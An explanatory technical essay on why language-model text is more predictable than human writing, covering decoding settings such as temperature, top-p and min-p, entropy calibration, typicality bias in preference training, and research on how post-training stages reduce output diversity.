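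In a test on story writing, the method produced less repetition than some top-k and top-p settings, but readers rated the stories from all the sampling methods about the same, with averages between 4.09 and 4.15. The human stories scored 4.12.

As evidence for their hypothesis, Meister and colleagues showed that the gap between a word's surprisal and the local entropy is centred near zero in human text. But any accurate model would give an average gap of zero for any source, because entropy is defined as average surprisal. The narrow spread of the gaps is better evidence, though many human choices still fall outside a strict limit. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran five open models over human fiction, news and Wikipedia articles and checked which of the writers' tokens each sampling rule would have allowed. Locally typical sampling would have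 excluded 54.9 per cent of the tokens with τ at 0.2 and 8.8 per cent with τ at 0.9, the same share as top-p at 0.9.

The coin shows how the local condition can go wrong. Heads has a surprisal of 0.74 bits and tails 1.32, so heads is closer to the entropy of 0.97. With τ at 0.5, locally typical sampling would pick heads on every toss and produce the all-heads sequence, which Shannon's typical set leaves out. A typical text can contain both very predictable and very surprising words, as long as their average surprisal is close to the entropy.

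### The argument from Grice

Holtzman and colleagues offered an explanation for why human text is not the most probable text. It draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as the occasion requires and no more. Their argument comes close to premise A, and runs as follows:

1. People avoid stating the obvious.
2. Human writing therefore does not make every word as predictable as possible.
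3. A model that assigns probabilities one word at a time, without a model of the whole text, has trouble capturing this.
4. Larger models trained on the same per-word objective are unlikely to solve the problem, because they are "forced to favor the lowest common denominator".

There is good evidence that people often leave out the obvious. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, report that "green banana" is 332 per cent more frequent than "yellow banana" in a large collection of books. Most bananas people see are yellow, so writers seldom mention the colour.

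People do not always avoid redundancy, however. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, looked for sentences that already followed from the five before them. These made up between 0.24 and 1.88 per cent of sentences across six text collections, including books, news and reviews. The researchers estimated that a speaker who always avoided redundancy would produce fewer than one such sentence in ten thousand. People repeat themselves to explain a point, among other reasons. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) adds that some redundancy protects against a listener's mistakes.

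The second step is true, but Grice isn't needed to explain it. A long series of flips of a biased coin rarely matches the most probable sequence, though no intention to inform is involved. The same is true of any source with some randomness at each step. The lower probability of human text compared with beam search output is therefore weak evidence about why people write as they do.

People avoid the obvious, but the argument is wrong to conclude from this that a model of people cannot. Next-token probabilities can express any distribution over whole texts, including one in which writers plan ahead and leave out what readers know. The loss is lowest when a model matches its data, so if writers mention green bananas more often than yellow ones, a model trained on their text should too.

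Paik and colleagues tested whether models pick up this habit. They asked people how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of eleven colours, and compared the answers with colour mentions in text and with the predictions of GPT-2 and two families of models trained to fill in missing words. The models' predictions matched the text more closely than they matched people's answers. Paik and colleagues regard this as a defect because it distorts the models' picture of the world. In terms of the argument from Grice, models trained on word prediction had learned the human tendency to leave out the obvious.

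Larger models can also state obvious facts when asked. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models such as PaLM and GPT-3 for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models can overcome some of this bias.

Merrill and colleagues found that, on most of their tests, models gave a higher probability to sentences that already followed from the text than to other sentences, whereas models that had learned from writers who never repeat themselves should give them a low probability. The effect was generally stronger in models that predicted text better, which suggests that it reflects real redundancy in human writing more than a failure to learn. But Merrill and colleagues warn that transformers tend to copy from their context and may overestimate how likely exact repetition is.

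Garcés Arias and colleagues provide a more direct check. If models systematically gave too little probability to the informative words that people choose, discarding the least probable tokens would exclude many more human choices than the models' probabilities implied. At top-p 0.9, the discarded tokens had about 8 per cent of the models' probability, and people had chosen them 8.8 per cent of the time. The match was similarly close at the other settings. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that an overall match can hide errors in particular contexts, but it suggests that any general bias towards obvious words is small.

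### Generic words and imperfect learning

A narrower version of the argument holds when a model has learned badly and the decoding rule favours high probability. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, prove a simple result that applies to word choice. Suppose there are 20 equally common kinds of scene. Each has its own apt word, which writers use 70 per cent of the time, and they use a generic word shared by all the scenes the other 30 per cent. A model that can't tell the scenes apart minimises its loss by giving the generic word a probability of 30 per cent and each of the 20 apt words 3.5 per cent.

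Greedy decoding from this model always produces the generic word, although writers prefer the apt word in every scene. Sampling produces the generic word 30 per cent of the time, as people do, but the apt words it produces usually belong to a different scene. A poorly trained model can therefore be bland under greedy decoding and incoherent under sampling. Better learning would fix both faults without changing the objective.

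### Models of 2025 and 2026

Pipis and colleagues looked for the same two factors in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. They gave several open models problems from a mathematics competition and counted a response as looping if it contained the same long phrase at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperature, and the models looped less often as the temperature rose. So Holtzman and colleagues' finding about greedy decoding still holds for some recent models. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production (2025)* describes deployed systems that repeat themselves until they reach their length limit.

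Their pessimism about larger models has held up less well. With greedy decoding, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76 per cent of responses, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family looped in 37 per cent. Another small model looped in 30 per cent, while the larger model whose output it was trained on looped in 4 per cent. In one case, Pipis and colleagues had the larger model greedily continue the small model's text from just before its final loop, and it made substantial progress without getting stuck. Several ordinary instruction-tuned models also looped very little. These differences suggest that errors in learning contribute to looping, though harder problems still caused more looping in most of the models.

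*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) gives further reason to revise the likelihood trap, although it measured correctness rather than the quality of prose. It compared eight decoding methods on models from the Qwen and Olmo families, using six benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, medicine and coding. Within a benchmark, more probable answers were often more likely to be right, partly because a model tends to be more confident on questions it can answer. Among 32 answers to the same question, probability and correctness were on average unrelated, except in mathematics, where the relation was positive. Decoding methods that found more probable answers did not reliably find more correct ones.

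So there is no single point beyond which higher probability always does harm. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model (2025)* reaches a compatible conclusion from tests on mathematics and common-sense questions: very low probability is a useful sign of a bad answer, but maximising probability is a poor way to find a good one.

The evidence that quality peaks near the entropy still comes mainly from GPT-2 and BART, and the claim is harder to apply to a current assistant. Meister and colleagues used the model's entropy as a stand-in for that of human language, which is reasonable only if the model closely imitates human writing. If post-training narrows the range of a model's answers, its entropy falls too. Ordinary samples would then be typical of the model but much more predictable than human writing.

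## How sampling settings make output more predictable

Developers choose the decoding settings that turn a model's probabilities into text, and most of these settings make probable tokens even more probable. Premise B, that models in use write more probable text than people do, could therefore be true even of a model that had perfectly learned the frequencies of human text.

### Greedy decoding, temperature and truncation

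Write p(x) for the probability that a model gives token x at some point in a text. Greedy decoding picks the token with the largest p(x). Temperature, T, changes all the probabilities before sampling:

p_T(x) = p(x)^(1/T) / Σ p(y)^(1/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a temperature close to 0 amounts to greedy decoding, and a very high one makes all tokens almost equally likely. The novelists in the earlier example used "said" 70 per cent of the time, "replied" 20 per cent and "growled" 10 per cent. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The squares are 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.54, and dividing each by 0.54 gives new probabilities of about 91, 7 and 2 per cent.

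Truncation removes tokens altogether. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, write all such methods in one form. Each method picks an allowed set A, gives every token outside it a probability of zero, and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, Z:

p_A(x) = p(x)/Z if x is in A, and 0 otherwise

The common methods differ only in how they pick the set:

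| Method | Allowed set | A setting that removes "growled" |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | The k most probable tokens | k = 2 |
| Top-p | The fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p | p = 0.8 |
| Min-p | Every token at least m times as probable as the top token | m = 0.2 |

With any of these three settings, the model would write "said" 78 per cent of the time, "replied" 22 per cent and "growled" never.

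Collision entropy is minus the base-2 logarithm of the chance that two independent draws coincide. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) proves that lowering the temperature always reduces the collision entropy of a next-token distribution, unless its tokens are all equally likely, and that cutting off the least probable tokens always reduces it. The tokens that remain after a cutoff have an average probability at least as high as before, and rescaling then raises that average. For example, keeping 20 of 100 equally likely tokens lowers collision entropy by 2.3 bits.

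### Small changes over many tokens

Moving "said" from 70 to 91 per cent makes little difference to one sentence. The effect builds up over a story. Here is what happens with ten such choices, assuming that each is independent of the others:

| | T = 1 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten verbs are "said" | 3% | 38% |
| "Growled" appears at least once | 65% | 17% |
| Two stories have the same ten verbs | 0.2% | 15% |

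Over a hundred choices, the total entropy falls from 80 nats to 35, so the number of sequences the model is likely to produce drops from roughly 10³⁵ to 10¹⁵. Nearly all of the remaining sequences consist mostly of "said".

Word counts can miss predictability that comes from context, because a text can follow almost automatically from its context and still have an ordinary-looking vocabulary. Srivastava took the next-token probabilities of a small Qwen model at 200 points in four books and set the temperature to 0.1. Two tokens drawn at the same point agreed 90 per cent of the time on average. Two tokens drawn at randomly chosen points agreed only 2 per cent of the time, because different contexts make different words likely.

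### Why developers truncate

Because next-token loss punishes zero probabilities so heavily, a model leaves some probability on nearly every token. Hewitt and colleagues treat the model's distribution as a mixture of the true distribution p* and a nearly uniform one, u:

p = λp* + (1 − λ)u

On this view, truncation is an attempt to remove u and recover the words that a writer might really have used.

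If 1 per cent of the probability at each step lies on nonsense, a 200-token text has a 13 per cent chance of avoiding it. One bad token can also spoil the tokens after it. Hewitt and colleagues show this with a model that predicts each word from counts of which words followed the previous four in its training data. When they mixed in a uniform distribution, the model produced a plausible medical sentence until it drew a word that had never followed the previous four in that data. It had no counts for the new context, so the rest of the passage was a string of unrelated words.

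Truncation also removes good words. Hewitt and colleagues report that GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald". Top-p sampling at 0.95 then excludes every other word, including all other surnames. They proposed a rule that cuts a word only if its probability is below a fixed threshold and also below a second threshold that depends on the distribution's entropy. Human raters found long documents written with this rule more plausible than those from earlier truncation methods.

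The losses add up over a passage, as they do with temperature. In the study by Garcés Arias and colleagues, top-p at 0.9 ruled out 8.8 per cent of human tokens. If those tokens were distributed independently of one another, top-p at that setting could reproduce only about one in ten thousand human passages of 100 tokens.

### Entropy that rises as a model writes

Truncation might become unnecessary if larger models made fewer bad choices. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tests whether they do by comparing the average surprisal of a model's own unaltered samples (its entropy) with the average surprisal of human text (its loss). The paper calls a model calibrated if the two are equal. If the entropy is higher than the loss, the model assigns lower probability to its own samples than to human writing, and premise B is false. If the entropy is lower,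 premise B is true.

Researchers ran 19 base models with between 410 million and 72 billion parameters. Each model received the first 128 tokens of Wikipedia passages, stories from a Reddit writing forum and solutions to programming problems, and continued each for up to 1,024 tokens. The loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy of the models' own text rose steadily above it. Under unaltered sampling, these base models wrote less predictable text than people did, and the gap widened the longer they wrote.

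Cao and colleagues fitted the gap as a power of model size to see whether scale helped. An exponent of 0 would mean that size made no difference.

| Model families | Wikipedia and stories | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Pythia | about 0 | about −0.2 |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | about −0.13 | about −0.35 |

Making a model ten times larger shrinks the gap by about a quarter if the exponent is −0.13, and by more than half if it is −0.35. For prose, the larger models predicted human text better than the smaller ones but drifted almost as badly when they wrote their own.

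The explanation that Cao and colleagues propose starts from rare tokens. In their simplified setting, a learner counts m tokens drawn from a distribution in which the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. The learner writes normally until it produces a token that it saw only once in training. From then on it is derailed, and its entropy is higher by a fixed amount. If the chance of derailing at each step is small, the expected entropy rises in a straight line as the text gets longer. That chance shrinks with more data in proportion to

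m^(1/α − 1)

When α is close to 1, as it is for English words, the exponent is close to 0. More data provides more examples of rare words already seen, but also brings in new words seen only once. For code, α is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33. The predicted exponents for the two kinds of prose are 0.09 and −0.10.

The predicted exponents are fairly close to the measured ones, but Cao and colleagues caution that three datasets are too few to establish the relationship. The learner in their setting also ignores word order, so the result depends on rare ideas and constructions behaving like rare words. The result still explains why people use about as much truncation with large models as with small ones.

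At under 1 nat per token, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model produced a long list of storm names and what appears to be a copied Wikipedia article about an episode of *The Office*. At about 2.5 nats it wrote ordinary encyclopedia prose, and at about 5 nats its output was incoherent. Text at both extremes also scored lower on an automatic measure of resemblance to human text. This adds to the scarce evidence that text can be too surprising as well as too predictable, though the measure can't replace human readers' judgments.

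### Lower entropy and higher loss

Lowering the temperature reduces the entropy, but Cao and colleagues found that it also raises the loss on human text. For the verbs novelists use to report speech, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the entropy from 0.80 to 0.35 nats. The loss on the novelists' writing rises from 0.80 to 0.99 because they still write "replied" and "growled" as often as before, while the sharpened distribution gives those words little probability. The model matched the novelists' word frequencies exactly before the temperature was lowered, so the temperature setting alone made premise B true.

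In a base model whose entropy is too high, lowering the temperature slightly can make entropy match loss, but lowering it further pushes entropy below loss. Even when the two match, the model covers human writing less well than it did at the original temperature. Cao and colleagues measure diversity by loss on human text because a model can score well only if it gives reasonable probability to everything people write.

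Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, similarly lowered entropy and raised the loss on human text, leaving the largest models with too little entropy. For those models, premise B holds even before anyone lowers the temperature or truncates. In the Llama 3 family, however, tuning seemed to make the gap larger. Cao and colleagues suspect this was due to a fault in how the software splits text into tokens for those models.

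### Why a higher temperature adds nonsense first

If a low temperature makes text too predictable, an obvious remedy is to raise it. The difficulty is the number of bad tokens. Suppose the three verbs share 99 per cent of the probability in their usual proportions, and the last 1 per cent is spread evenly over 50,000 tokens that make no sense in the sentence:

| | T = 1 | T = 1.2 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
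| said | 69% | 58% | 26% |
| replied | 20% | 20% | 11% |
| growled | 10% | 11% | 7% |
| nonsense | 1% | 10% | 56% |

Each nonsense token remains very improbable, but their combined probability soon exceeds that of the verbs. "Growled" becomes slightly more likely at first, then less likely than it was at the start.

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 14 models, reports that real distributions cause similar trouble. It describes two faults, poor order calibration and poor shape calibration. A model has good order calibration if it ranks every valid next token above every invalid one. It has good shape calibration if it gives each token probability in proportion to the number of valid answers that begin with it.

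To examine order, they had a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters write a very short story beginning with "In". They forced it to continue with tokens from far down its ranking, let it finish greedily, and asked a language model to grade the results. The grader agreed with human labels about 81 per cent of the time. These are some of the continuations:

| Rank | Token | Opening of the story | Grade out of 10 |
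|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2045 | "In 2045, the last library" | 10 |
| 201 | Obsidian | "In Obsidian City" | 10 |
| 208 | eeded | "Ineeded to write a story" | 7 |
| 507 | ebriated | "Inebriated by the scent of rain" | 10 |
| 23,606 | gone | "In gone, the clock struck thirteen" | 7 |
| 35,007 | Darth | "In Darth Vader's castle" | 10 |

No cutoff by rank can keep the valid tokens "Obsidian" and "ebriated" but drop the invalid "eeded". Top-k sampling with k set to 50 would drop all three. Larger models were only slightly better at ranking valid tokens above invalid ones. When the cutoff was set so that 80 per cent of the tokens kept were valid, the share of all valid continuations kept was low and did not rise consistently with model size.

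The losses multiply from step to step. If a cutoff strict enough to exclude errors also excludes a tenth of the valid continuations at each of 20 steps, only 12 per cent of the valid texts can still be generated. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this result for every method that cuts by rank, including those that choose a new cutoff for each token.

To measure how much variety cutoffs such as top-k, min-p and top-p were removing, researchers sampled only from tokens already labelled valid for the first two steps, then let the model continue normally. The outputs scored 0.40 for variety in meaning, where a higher score means more variety. Among settings that kept at least 80 per cent of outputs valid, the best scores were 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for top-p. Temperature without truncation also scored 0.25. The ranking is less certain than these averages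 make it look, because the spread around each was between 0.11 and 0.15.

The shape of the probability distribution can cause sampling to fail even when every valid token ranks above every invalid one. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found such a ranking when they asked a Llama model for a random US state. A cutoff set using only the number of valid tokens at each step could achieve full validity and full variety, but ordinary top-k, top-p and min-p could not locate the boundary. Typically a few top tokens hold most of the probability and a long tail holds the rest, so a temperature high enough to even out the top also makes the tail more likely. Another proof covers the case where valid tokens come first and probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. In that case, as the validity requirement becomes strict, the share of valid answers that sampling can reach at least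 halves with every step that offers a choice.

Current commercial models show the same narrowness. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to name a random city, most of its answers were Valparaíso, Chile.

Shape calibration is a good standard when the prompt asks for a random city, but a poor one for prose, because it counts all valid answers as equally desirable, whereas novelists prefer "said" to "growled". A model that matched human writing exactly would fail the shape test. It might also fail the order test, since a misspelling common on the web can be more frequent than an apt but unusual word. So although the study explains why sampling settings are a blunt way to add variety, it doesn't show that the models learned human frequencies badly. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also leave open which stage of training causes the faults.

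### The same loss with different samplers

Srivastava separated the effect of sampling from that of the loss more cleanly, by keeping the loss fixed and changing only the sampler. The experiments trained models on their own output. The main comparison of samplers started from a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, which generated text, trained on it with ordinary next-token loss, and repeated the cycle for nine generations. Some runs generated the text with top-p at 0.80, and others sampled without truncation. Srivastava then compared the resulting models by sampling from all of them with top-p at 0.95.

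The collision entropy of the word counts started at 6.85 bits, which means that two words picked at random from the text were the same about once in 115 tries. After nine generations, it fell to 5.59 bits (about once in 48) with truncation and rose to 7.58 bits (about once in 191) without it.

The loss cannot explain this difference of 2 bits, because it was the same in both cases. Ten comparisons, covering several languages and model families, agreed on the ranking: in every one, the truncated runs ended with lower collision entropy than the untruncated ones. The rise without truncation was less general, as some of the results show:

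| Model | Start | Top-p 0.80 | No truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| German GPT-2 | 7.51 | 5.67 | 7.65 |
| Spanish GPT-2 | 6.32 | 4.80 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 6.61 | 5.50 | 6.71 |
| Hindi GPT-2 | 7.26 | 5.07 | 7.10 |

In an instruction-tuned Qwen model, collision entropy rose from 7.62 to 8.13 bits despite truncation, but this apparent exception depended on the repetition penalty in the model's default settings. The penalty makes tokens already in the text less likely to recur. When Srivastava turned it off, the truncated runs ended at 5.54 bits.

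Higher collision entropy did not mean better prose. In a related set of untruncated GPT-2 runs, the word "the" fell from 4.9 to 1.8 per cent of the text, and the number of different words fell by 43 per cent in texts of equal length. The models used the remaining words more evenly, but their perplexity on a Jane Austen novel rose to 3.8 times its original value. Truncation raised perplexity far more, from 50 to 2,189 on human text in the main comparison.

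These experiments show that truncation can concentrate a model's text on common words without any change to the training objective. They exaggerate the effect, because each model learns from text that the previous one has already narrowed, while someone who uses a chatbot once gets only one round of truncation. The models were also small, with at most about 1.5 billion parameters.

The loss indirectly leads developers to favour common words, though it does not favour them itself. It rewards a model for leaving some probability on almost every token, which makes unaltered samples drift into nonsense. Developers respond by truncating the distribution or lowering the temperature, and both make the text more predictable.

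### Sampling that looks ahead

In principle, a model could avoid the drift without losing variety. Cao and colleagues prove this for a method that adjusts each token according to what would follow it:

new p(x) ∝ p(x)^(1+α) × e^(−αH(x))

H(x) is the entropy of everything the model would go on to write after x. When α is above zero, the first factor sharpens the distribution, as a lower temperature does, and the second penalises tokens that lead to chaotic text. Unlike a method based on rank alone, this could leave a rare but sensible word with much of its probability while an equally rare fragment loses most of its.

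For each position, the method picks the α that gives the lowest loss on human text. Since α = 0 leaves the model unchanged, the loss cannot increase. At the best α, a small change in α barely changes the loss, and the proof uses this condition to show that entropy and loss nearly match. The proof assumes that some algorithm can learn to predict H(x) accurately. Cao and colleagues say that the method is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token.

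*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) introduces EPIC, a practical variant of this method. EPIC multiplies each token's probability by e^(−αH(x)), but estimates H(x) only over the next few tokens (four in the calibration test). It also rules out most candidates early because they could not win even with the most favourable value of H(x). Ahmed and Singh estimate that about four candidates per step need a full calculation. In their tests, the entropy of EPIC's output stayed much closer to the target than that of top-k, top-p or min-p.

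For stories, they asked a language model to compare each method's output with that of min-p:

| Method | Preferred to min-p | Overlap between outputs |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 58% | 1.55 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 54% | 1.84 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 51% | 1.92 |
| Temperature 1.5 alone | 0% | 0.69 |

Lower overlap means the stories share fewer phrases. Temperature 1.5 produced the least overlap and never won a comparison, because its output was almost always gibberish. EPIC's overlap was about the same as that of human stories.

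EPIC also solved 85 per cent of a sample of school mathematics problems, compared with 79 per cent for greedy decoding. The published percentages are all consistent with a sample of 82 problems, which would make the lead five problems. EPIC's advantage over top-k on stories is modest too, and no human readers took part in the evaluation. Because α is a single number for any one task, the formula can steer the text away from chaos or away from monotony, but not both at once.

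## How instruction and preference training narrow the output

Post-training changes the probabilities a model produces, before any sampling settings are applied to them. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning left the largest models with too little entropy, which supports premise B, that models in use write more probable text than people do. The mathematics of preference training shows one way this can happen.

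### The optimum of reward training

RLHF balances the reward model's score against a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. Write y for a complete answer to some prompt, r(y) for its reward, π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference model. Training tries to maximise

(average of r(y) over answers drawn from π) − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

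where β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence here is the reverse one. To find the best π, define a new distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we put this in place of r(y), the π_ref terms cancel, and the quantity to be maximised becomes

β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

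The first term does not depend on π, and the second is highest when π equals π*. Ideal training would therefore produce π*, which multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(reward/β). DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

Under this formula, two answers with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had before training, so common answers gain no extra advantage. If a checker gives 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one, training makes wrong answers rarer and leaves the right ones in their old proportions. But small differences in reward can have large effects. With β at 0.1, if one answer scores half a point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 150.

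### Typicality bias

The picture changes if the reward itself depends on how familiar an answer is. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that it does, because the people who compare answers tend to prefer familiar text. They draw on psychological research which found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and judge text that is easy to process to be truer and better. They call this preference typicality bias and model it by adding a term to the reward:

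r(y) = quality(y) + α log π_ref(y)

The log-probability of the answer under the reference model stands in for its familiarity, and α is the weight that raters give to it. In the formula for the optimum, the new term becomes π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, so that

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality(y)/β)

If α is above zero, the power is above 1. Among equally good answers, this has the same form as lowering the temperature, but it acts on whole answers instead of single tokens.

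Suppose a reference model knows four jokes about coffee, all equally funny, and tells them 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the time. Here is what the optimum looks like for different amounts of bias:

| | No bias | α = β | α = 5β |
|---|---|---|---|
| First joke | 40% | 53% | 84% |
| Second joke | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| Third joke | 20% | 13% | 1% |
| Fourth joke | 10% | 3% | 0.02% |
| Two requests get the same joke | 30% | 39% | 72% |
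| Average surprisal under the reference model | 1.85 bits | 1.65 bits | 1.40 bits |

Without a bias toward familiar text, training changes nothing, because there is no difference in quality to reward. Adding the bias makes training favor the more familiar jokes. The last row is a small example of premise B. If the reference model produced each joke exactly as often as people do, the trained model's jokes would be more probable than people's. *Verbalized Sampling* shows the extreme case, in which five requests for a coffee joke all return the one about the coffee that got mugged.

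Collecting more ratings would not remove the effect. Skobelev and colleagues point out that a reward model with a perfect estimate of raters' preferences will also reproduce their typicality bias.

### Evidence that raters prefer familiar text

To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and calculated how probable each answer was under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 with the first model and 0.65 with the second, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when it went from one standard deviation less probable than its rival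 to one standard deviation more probable. The effect also held across all 28,283 pairs after they adjusted for differences in correctness.

A second test covered five smaller base models and four preference datasets. The base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 52 to 62 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. This is weaker evidence of a human bias, because GPT-4 rather than people supplied the preferences in one dataset, and the test did not adjust for quality, so the preferred answers may have been better. The HelpSteer comparison is more careful, but two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, and clearer answers may also be more probable.

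The size of the effect is also uncertain because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the estimates of α rest on the average log-probability per token. If raters respond to the average, the power for an answer of n tokens is 1 + α/(βn). With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the power would be about 1.4 for a 15-token joke but only 1.06 for a 100-token paragraph. The ratings are therefore stronger evidence for the direction of the bias than for a severe collapse in long answers.

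*Verbalized Sampling*, a paper named after a prompting method meant to restore variety, also measures how variety changes over training. It follows Llama 3.1 70B through Tulu 3, an openly documented post-training recipe. A score for how much answers to the same request differ in meaning fell from 22.5 per cent in the base model to 5.3 per cent after DPO. Supervised fine-tuning, which came before DPO, caused some of the loss, so typicality bias cannot be the whole explanation.

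### Variety at each stage of training

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) separated the stages more systematically. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy, or checkpoint, after every stage of training. The study covered 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each, all descended from one base model by three routes:

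- **Think** models learn to write out their reasoning before answering. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
- **Instruct** models answer directly. They start from the fine-tuned Think model and go through another round of fine-tuning, on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, before their own DPO and reinforcement learning.
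- **RL-Zero** models skip fine-tuning and DPO. Their developers applied reinforcement learning straight to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

The 15 tasks included summaries, programs, mathematics problems, stories and questions on contested topics. Each model wrote 16 answers to each prompt at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. A separate network converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity as the average distance between the 16 lists. For the Think models, they compared only the final answers, without the written reasoning.

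These are the average changes, as percentages of the base model's diversity:

| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Both full routes lost about two thirds of the base model's diversity, but at different stages. Think had nearly all of this loss in fine-tuning, while Instruct lost a good deal more in DPO. According to Karouzos and colleagues, this is because the fine-tuned Think model already gave such similar answers that DPO had little diversity left to remove, whereas the fine-tuned Instruct model still had some. The losses were especially large on PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics, where both routes kept only 22 per cent of the diversity.

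The sampling settings explain little of this. The base model's answers were only modestly more varied at the higher temperature its developers recommend. The written reasoning is not the main cause either. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without it, diversity stayed about the same on most tasks. It rose clearly for summaries, but their quality fell.

Reinforcement learning narrowed the output the least, though this finding has limits. The Olmo 3 version has no KL penalty, so the formula for the optimum does not apply to it. Its rewards also differ from a human rater's general approval, through which typicality bias would enter. RL-Zero may have kept its variety partly because training changed it less. On school mathematics problems, RL-Zero models were right on the first attempt 50 to 61 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per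 cent for the final Think model.

### Better stories that are more alike

For the story task, the models responded to prompts from a Reddit writing forum. The base model varied most on this task, and both full routes reduced its semantic diversity by 63 per cent. Another measure, which estimates the number of distinct answers among the 16, fell from 6.9 to 2.6.

A language model acting as judge preferred the final Think and Instruct stories to the base model's over 97 per cent of the time. RL-Zero's stories were about as diverse as the base model's, but the judge preferred them only about half the time. A reader who asks for one story therefore seems better off with a tuned model, though someone who reads many of its stories will notice how similar they are.

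Some of the base model's variety may have had little value, since output that stops being a story also increases the average distance between answers. That would help explain the judge's lopsided verdicts. Karouzos and colleagues treat the judge's preferences as supplementary evidence because automatic judges of creative work have known problems.

As the stories' content became more uniform, a score for variety of words and phrases rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model. Repetition within a story also lowers this score, so the rise may partly reflect fewer loops. Still, the result shows why a loss of semantic diversity does not by itself establish premise B. Sixteen stories can share a plot and a mood while each uses words to which a given model assigns low probability.

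### The choice of examples

Supervised fine-tuning narrowed the output more than any other single stage, although it uses the same next-token loss as pre-training. That loss rewards a model for matching its data, and the data had changed. Pre-training uses text by a vast number of people, whereas the Think examples came from two related models, both already post-trained. A model that learns to imitate them well will write with their narrow range. The result therefore doesn't revive premise A, the claim that next-token loss teaches a model to favour the most common continuation.

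The Instruct route gives the best evidence for this explanation. It began from the fine-tuned Think model, whose output was already 62 per cent less diverse than the base model's. More fine-tuning with the same kind of loss function, on examples from more sources, widened the output again and reduced that gap to 38 per cent. This fits Skobelev and colleagues' results from fine-tuning on survey answers.

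Karouzos and colleagues call the link with the data an association, because the two sets of examples differed in more than the number of sources. The Instruct examples also left out the reasoning and covered different kinds of request, and retraining a narrowed model may have effects of its own. An experiment that varied only the number of sources would show whether the link is causal. The advantage of broader data also did not last, because DPO and reinforcement learning brought the Instruct models down to about the same level as the Think models.

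### How much of the lost variety was error

One objection is that developers want to lose some variety. If a base model gives ten different answers to a sum and nine are wrong, a tuned model that always gives the right one is less varied but more useful.

Karouzos and colleagues tested this on six tasks with checkable answers by measuring semantic diversity twice, once over all 16 answers and once over the correct ones alone. If the lost variety had been nothing but error, the second figure would not have fallen. These are their scores for the base model and the final Instruct model, with the share of the overall fall that remains among correct answers:

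| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Requests with checkable constraints | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
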